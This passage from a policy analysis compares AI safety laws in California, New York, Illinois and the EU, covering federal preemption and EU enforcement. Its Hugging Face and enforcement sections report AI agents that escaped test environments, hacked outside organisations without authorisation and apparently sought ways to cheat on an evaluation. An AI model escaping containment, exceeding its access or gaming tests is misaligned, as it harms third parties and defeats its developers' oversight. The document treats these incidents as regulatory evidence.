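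Anthropic planned to use the new framework for "other regulatory requirements" as well as SB 53. That would make it a small example of one standard serving several jurisdictions. But the risks Anthropic listed when announcing the framework did not include harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU Code must always assess.

In the same announcement, Anthropic called for a federal law that would similarly require published frameworks, reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers. By July 2026, its head of state and local policy, Cesar Fernandez, had said that transparency and self-reporting were no longer sufficient, according to Politico reporting cited in *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026).

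### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Tokmakov, OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to align the bill with California's law. Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to remove the ban and follow California's approach more closely. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and created an office to oversee labs.

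Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. The law requires an independent audit every year. California had cut a similar audit requirement less than a year earlier.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
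| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main addition | Published safety frameworks | A state office to oversee labs | Annual independent audits |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

This is a de jure California effect, at least within the United States, but it did not always raise standards. Illinois legislators built on California's law, while opponents of a stricter bill in New York could point to it as a weaker model.

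According to Tokmakov, a California lawyer who advises technology companies, the two labs had different hopes for this process. Anthropic wanted each state to demand more than the last, and went on to support independent evaluations in Massachusetts. Lehane wanted "reverse federalism", his term for states copying one another until they have in effect created a national standard. Tokmakov thinks that most software firms cannot adapt their products state by state and will therefore build to the strictest law they cannot avoid. This claim, the de facto half of the argument, is plausible for a safety test, which a lab runs once for a model, but he offers it as advice to clients and does not measure what firms do.

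### The Hugging Face attack and *California v. OpenAI*

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

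The agents ran on experimental models, so the failure happened during development, the stage that the EU Act covers least well. SB 53 covers internal use and requires labs to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but they must report a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. A cyberattack that injures nobody could therefore fall outside the reporting rules even if it shows that a lab has lost control of its models.

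In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted labs to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger security requirements throughout development. The timing suggests that the attack did more to change OpenAI's position than SB 53 had.

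California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, broke its own internal policies and obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

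The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other laws. But the state's first major action against a frontier lab over a loss of control does not depend on SB 53 alone, and the state may not need SB 53 at all.

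The suit is good evidence that California is willing to take a powerful lab to court. It is weaker evidence that SB 53 works, since Bonta says he still lacks a full account of the incidents despite the law and his subpoenas. It also provides little evidence about foreign labs, since OpenAI is a Californian company.

### The federal challenge in court

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later.

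The commerce argument, like the Brussels effect, depends on developers typically training one model for the whole country. If one state regulates how developers build that model, a company in Texas may have to change a product it sells in Ohio. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument among others in a suit against Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* dates the suit to 9 April 2026. Colorado repealed the Act in May, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower law.

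SB 53's defenders can cite the Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision. They can also point out that courts are most suspicious of states that favour local companies, whereas SB 53 falls most heavily on Californian ones. The law mostly requires documents and reports, and a lab can usually satisfy several states with the same paperwork. A challenger could still argue that the burden on trade clearly outweighs the local benefit, but that argument would be easier to make against a law that dictated how labs train or test their models.

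Advocates of global standards value California's rules partly because labs cannot easily keep a separate model for California. That difficulty is also their opponents' best evidence that California is regulating the whole country. The legal answer is that labs choose to use one standard everywhere, and the state does not order them to.

Disclosure laws also face a free-speech challenge. In late 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warned that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger almost any disclosure law. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, saw the case as a preview of arguments against future transparency rules, but noted that OpenAI and Anthropic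 had published their summaries without suing. SB 53 would be an obvious next target if xAI won, because it relies so heavily on public disclosure.

### Preemption in Congress

Congress has the clearest power to displace state AI laws, but its early attempts failed. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An attempt to put a ban in the annual defence bill also failed, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

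The 2026 proposals offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In March, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states some of their authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier labs with a three-year preemption of state laws on model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

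Commentators disagreed about whether the draft Great American AI Act would displace SB 53. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could displace all three state frontier laws, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave the California and Illinois laws in place. DLA Piper's reading fits the draft's aim better, since all three state laws impose duties on developers.

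Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reports, risk assessments and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). California, New York and Illinois had already adopted largely the same duties. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested that state regulation might lead large companies to lobby for a federal law.

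If Congress passed such a bill, SB 53 could lose its force while its main ideas became national law. That would be a success for the California effect, provided the federal duties were at least as strong and were enforced. If Congress preempted the state laws and replaced them with weaker duties, neither California nor Illinois could still raise the standard by itself. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

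## Whether labs follow EU rules, and follow them outside Europe

Congress can override California's SB 53 but not the EU's AI Act, which any lab selling its models in Europe has to satisfy. The Act can set a global standard only if labs stay in the European market, the regulator enforces the rules, and labs follow the same practices elsewhere.

### Who signed the Code, and what binds Meta

Most of the leading American labs signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and the French lab Mistral. No Chinese lab was on it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

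The Commission said that for a year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act's safety duties still apply to any systemic-risk model Meta offers in the EU, but Meta has to design its own methods for meeting them and persuade the AI Office that those methods are adequate. The Commission can also fine a company merely for refusing a request for information, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

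Meta avoids the Code's specific minimums. Papadatos had found that Meta's safety framework left out loss of control, which signatories must always assess. Meta would have to argue that its own approach covers the Act's broader duty. It doesn't seem to object to every outside commitment. In September 2026, it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing a White House accord on AI controls and audits (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

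### Staying in the market is easier to see than complying

The large American labs either signed the Code or stayed in the EU market without signing, which supports the premise that they would rather accept the rules than leave. How well they comply is much harder to judge, because they send their documents to the AI Office through a platform that the European Commission keeps confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check Campos's guess that labs would fulfil at least 75% of the Code's commitments by mid-2026.

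The incidents of 2026 give partial evidence of whether labs follow EU rules. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the blog post came first.

OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) treats such a report as compulsory, while Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report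 it.

The same ambiguity affects whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside all of these. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that similar incidents in future may not have to be reported. A lab can therefore accept the EU's authority in general and still have a legal argument for not reporting a break-in.

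### What 96 companies can tell us about spread

The broadest data on spread come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which studied 2,973 companies across many industries. According to Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels effect. But the 47% describes a small group:

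| Group | Share of the row above | Companies (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

These 96 companies are about 3% of the sample. Hajdari's other percentages imply that about 34 of them are American and about 18 of those are information technology firms.

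A company that cites the Act may not follow it, or may be legally required to follow it. Hajdari first claims that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation under the Act, but later explains that it applies to foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. A Californian company that sells hiring software in Germany would be one of the 96, but its compliance there would be evidence of the Act's legal reach, not of a de facto Brussels effect.

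Most of these companies are not frontier labs either, and much of what the study measured, such as AI training for staff, has little to do with severe risks. Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight. But companies that discuss a foreign law in their disclosures may have had better governance to begin with.

The Foundation itself says the effect "is not yet broad-based" and is concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, is more hopeful, because companies may find it too complex and risky to run separate AI governance systems for different markets. But it also notes that some American firms redesigned only their European services under earlier EU technology laws.

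### Changes at the frontier labs

Safety frameworks are the best place to look for EU rules spreading beyond Europe, because a frontier lab usually has one framework for all its models. In September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities its framework tracks. Signatories of the Code must always assess that risk, and Google's framework is not limited to models sold in Europe. A de facto Brussels effect would look like this, but Google said the change built on its own research into manipulation, so it might have made the change without the Code.

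Anthropic fits the theory less well. It signed the Code but did not include manipulation in the risks it listed for its SB 53 framework. This suggests that it handles at least some European requirements in separate documents, which is much easier than making a separate model for each jurisdiction.

Better containment during testing would spread more reliably outside Europe. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the AI Office has asked labs whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. If a lab strengthened its test environments in response, it would protect potential victims in every country. But labs have other reasons to do this, including California's lawsuit, the White House accord and embarrassment over the break-ins, so it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to the EU.

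### Why the effect might stay small

Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Brussels effect would be limited. He was writing about the draft Act's rules for high-risk systems and transparency, before it had specific duties for GPAI models. He thought the effect would be strongest where a company runs one connected system worldwide. LinkedIn, for example, cannot easily separate the European part of an algorithm that learns from its whole network. A company that builds a separate hiring tool for each client could follow the Act only in Europe.

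A frontier model is more like LinkedIn's algorithm than the hiring tools, since the lab trains it once and sells it in many countries. This makes Engler's general conclusion less worrying for the Act's safety duties. But he also warned that companies may test less carefully when no regulator can check, and that applies directly to a model the lab doesn't sell in Europe.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to spread but worry that gaps in its protection of fundamental rights would spread with it. The Act borrows from product safety law, which typically measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of harm by its severity. They argue that this method misses some violations of fundamental rights, including harm that builds up from many minor acts. If other governments copied the Act, the EU might find it harder to close these gaps through international treaties.

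This objection is weaker for pandemics or large cyberattacks, because much of what safety researchers want labs to estimate is how likely and how severe these would be. But Almada and Radu also criticise the Act for stating requirements abstractly and leaving companies to work out what they mean. The Code has a similar weakness, because it lets labs choose many of their own risk thresholds. If it became a global standard, labs worldwide would have the same discretion.

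Few governments have copied the Act so far. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that Peru had passed laws resembling it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, but Canada's bill had already lapsed in January 2025. South Korea's law uses some of the same language but caps fines at 30 million won, about €21,000. CEPA attributes the Act's limited appeal to its complexity and high upfront costs for companies, and suggests that a major AI accident could still lead other governments to adopt it.

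For frontier AI, which countries copy the Act matters more than how many do. A copy in Peru would add little pressure on labs that already sell in Europe, while a similar law in the United States or China could bind the companies where they train their models. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects governments to borrow selectively from one another as they learn what works, with the EU as one influence among several. This would fall short of a global standard set in Brussels, but useful safety rules could still spread this way.

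Labs can also release models late in Europe or not at all. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after its first release in the United States and Britain. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models did not grant people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. Both cases show that a lab can treat Europe differently without training a separate model. They don't show that the AI Act drives labs away, because data protection law was a major concern in both. EU bodies may also have to wait for access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months.

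A lab that delays a model's European release still has to meet the Act's requirements to sell it there, and its safety work may benefit customers elsewhere who get the model earlier, so late releases weaken the argument less than they might seem to. If the lab never sells the model in Europe, the Act loses most of its influence over that model.

### The limits of EU power over Chinese labs

Bradford's first condition for the Brussels effect was a market too large for companies to give up. A Chinese lab that earns most of its money at home may care little about losing the European market, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine if the lab has no European assets. The Act still applies if the lab offers its model in the EU, even as a free download.

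Free downloads also make the Commission's strongest powers less useful. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but that would not remove copies people had already downloaded. The EU can at least test such models without the developer's help. Its cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are examining Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests may reveal dangers, but they don't require the developer to train its next model more safely.

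The Commission's first information requests went to more than 30 companies worldwide, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A substantive reply from a leading Chinese lab would be better evidence of EU influence than another American lab signing the Code, though it still wouldn't show that the lab follows EU rules outside Europe.

### Models that never leave the lab

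The Act's definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a lab uses its strongest model only internally, to write code and design experiments, and sells a weaker one in Europe, the Act covers the weaker model. It may not cover the stronger one unless the Commission counts the internal use as placing that model on the market.

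The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The Code also requires work before release, including safety assessments and a framework. These duties cover a model that the lab intends to sell in Europe. It is unclear whether they cover a model that the lab has not yet decided to sell or one that it keeps for itself. SB 53 covers the latter case more clearly.

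The Hugging Face attack led to a practical dispute over whether the EU AI Act covers models still being tested. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that changes if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

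If the courts accept the official's reading, the Commission could act after an escape like this one, but the reading would do less to prevent one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation designed around placing things on the market, which makes it hard to tell how it applies to unreleased models. This uncertainty matters most if labs' most dangerous models are unreleased.

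### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks, and the Commission has been able to fine them under the Act. The 3% cap on fines is $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion. In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that AI providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

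The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, asking how providers secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

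By October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The OpenAI case concerned Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and asked for more. The request is good evidence that the regulator does not simply accept what labs choose to tell it, though it is not a finding that either company broke the law.

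Critics want the Commission to go further. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called an earlier push for training-data summaries "a necessary first step" but said information requests alone were not enough to enforce the Act. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a lab threatened with restrictions could say it had fixed the problem or switched to another model.

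Three weeks was a quick start for a regulator with new powers. The more serious concern is that it may lack the staff to follow through. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Agence Europe counted 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's staff of 140. The Code's chairs had backed a safety unit of 100. Requests have gone to more than 30 companies, so the evaluation unit has roughly one person for each.

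American opposition could also limit enforcement. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Crum reports that pressure from Washington and European businesses had led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. The EU later delayed its rules for high-risk systems, but the powers over GPAI models took effect on schedule. Imposing a large fine or a recall despite American pressure would be much harder.

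Up to early December 2026, the publicly reported steps were requests and investigations, and no fine or recall had been announced. According to the European Commission, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, says the experts were concerned that labs were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. The panel met again on 23 November.

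According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office is also seeking advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term usually means that outside testers work inside a lab. They could see how the lab contains its models during development, but their legal right to examine a model the lab never plans to sell would be open to the same dispute as in the Hugging Face case.
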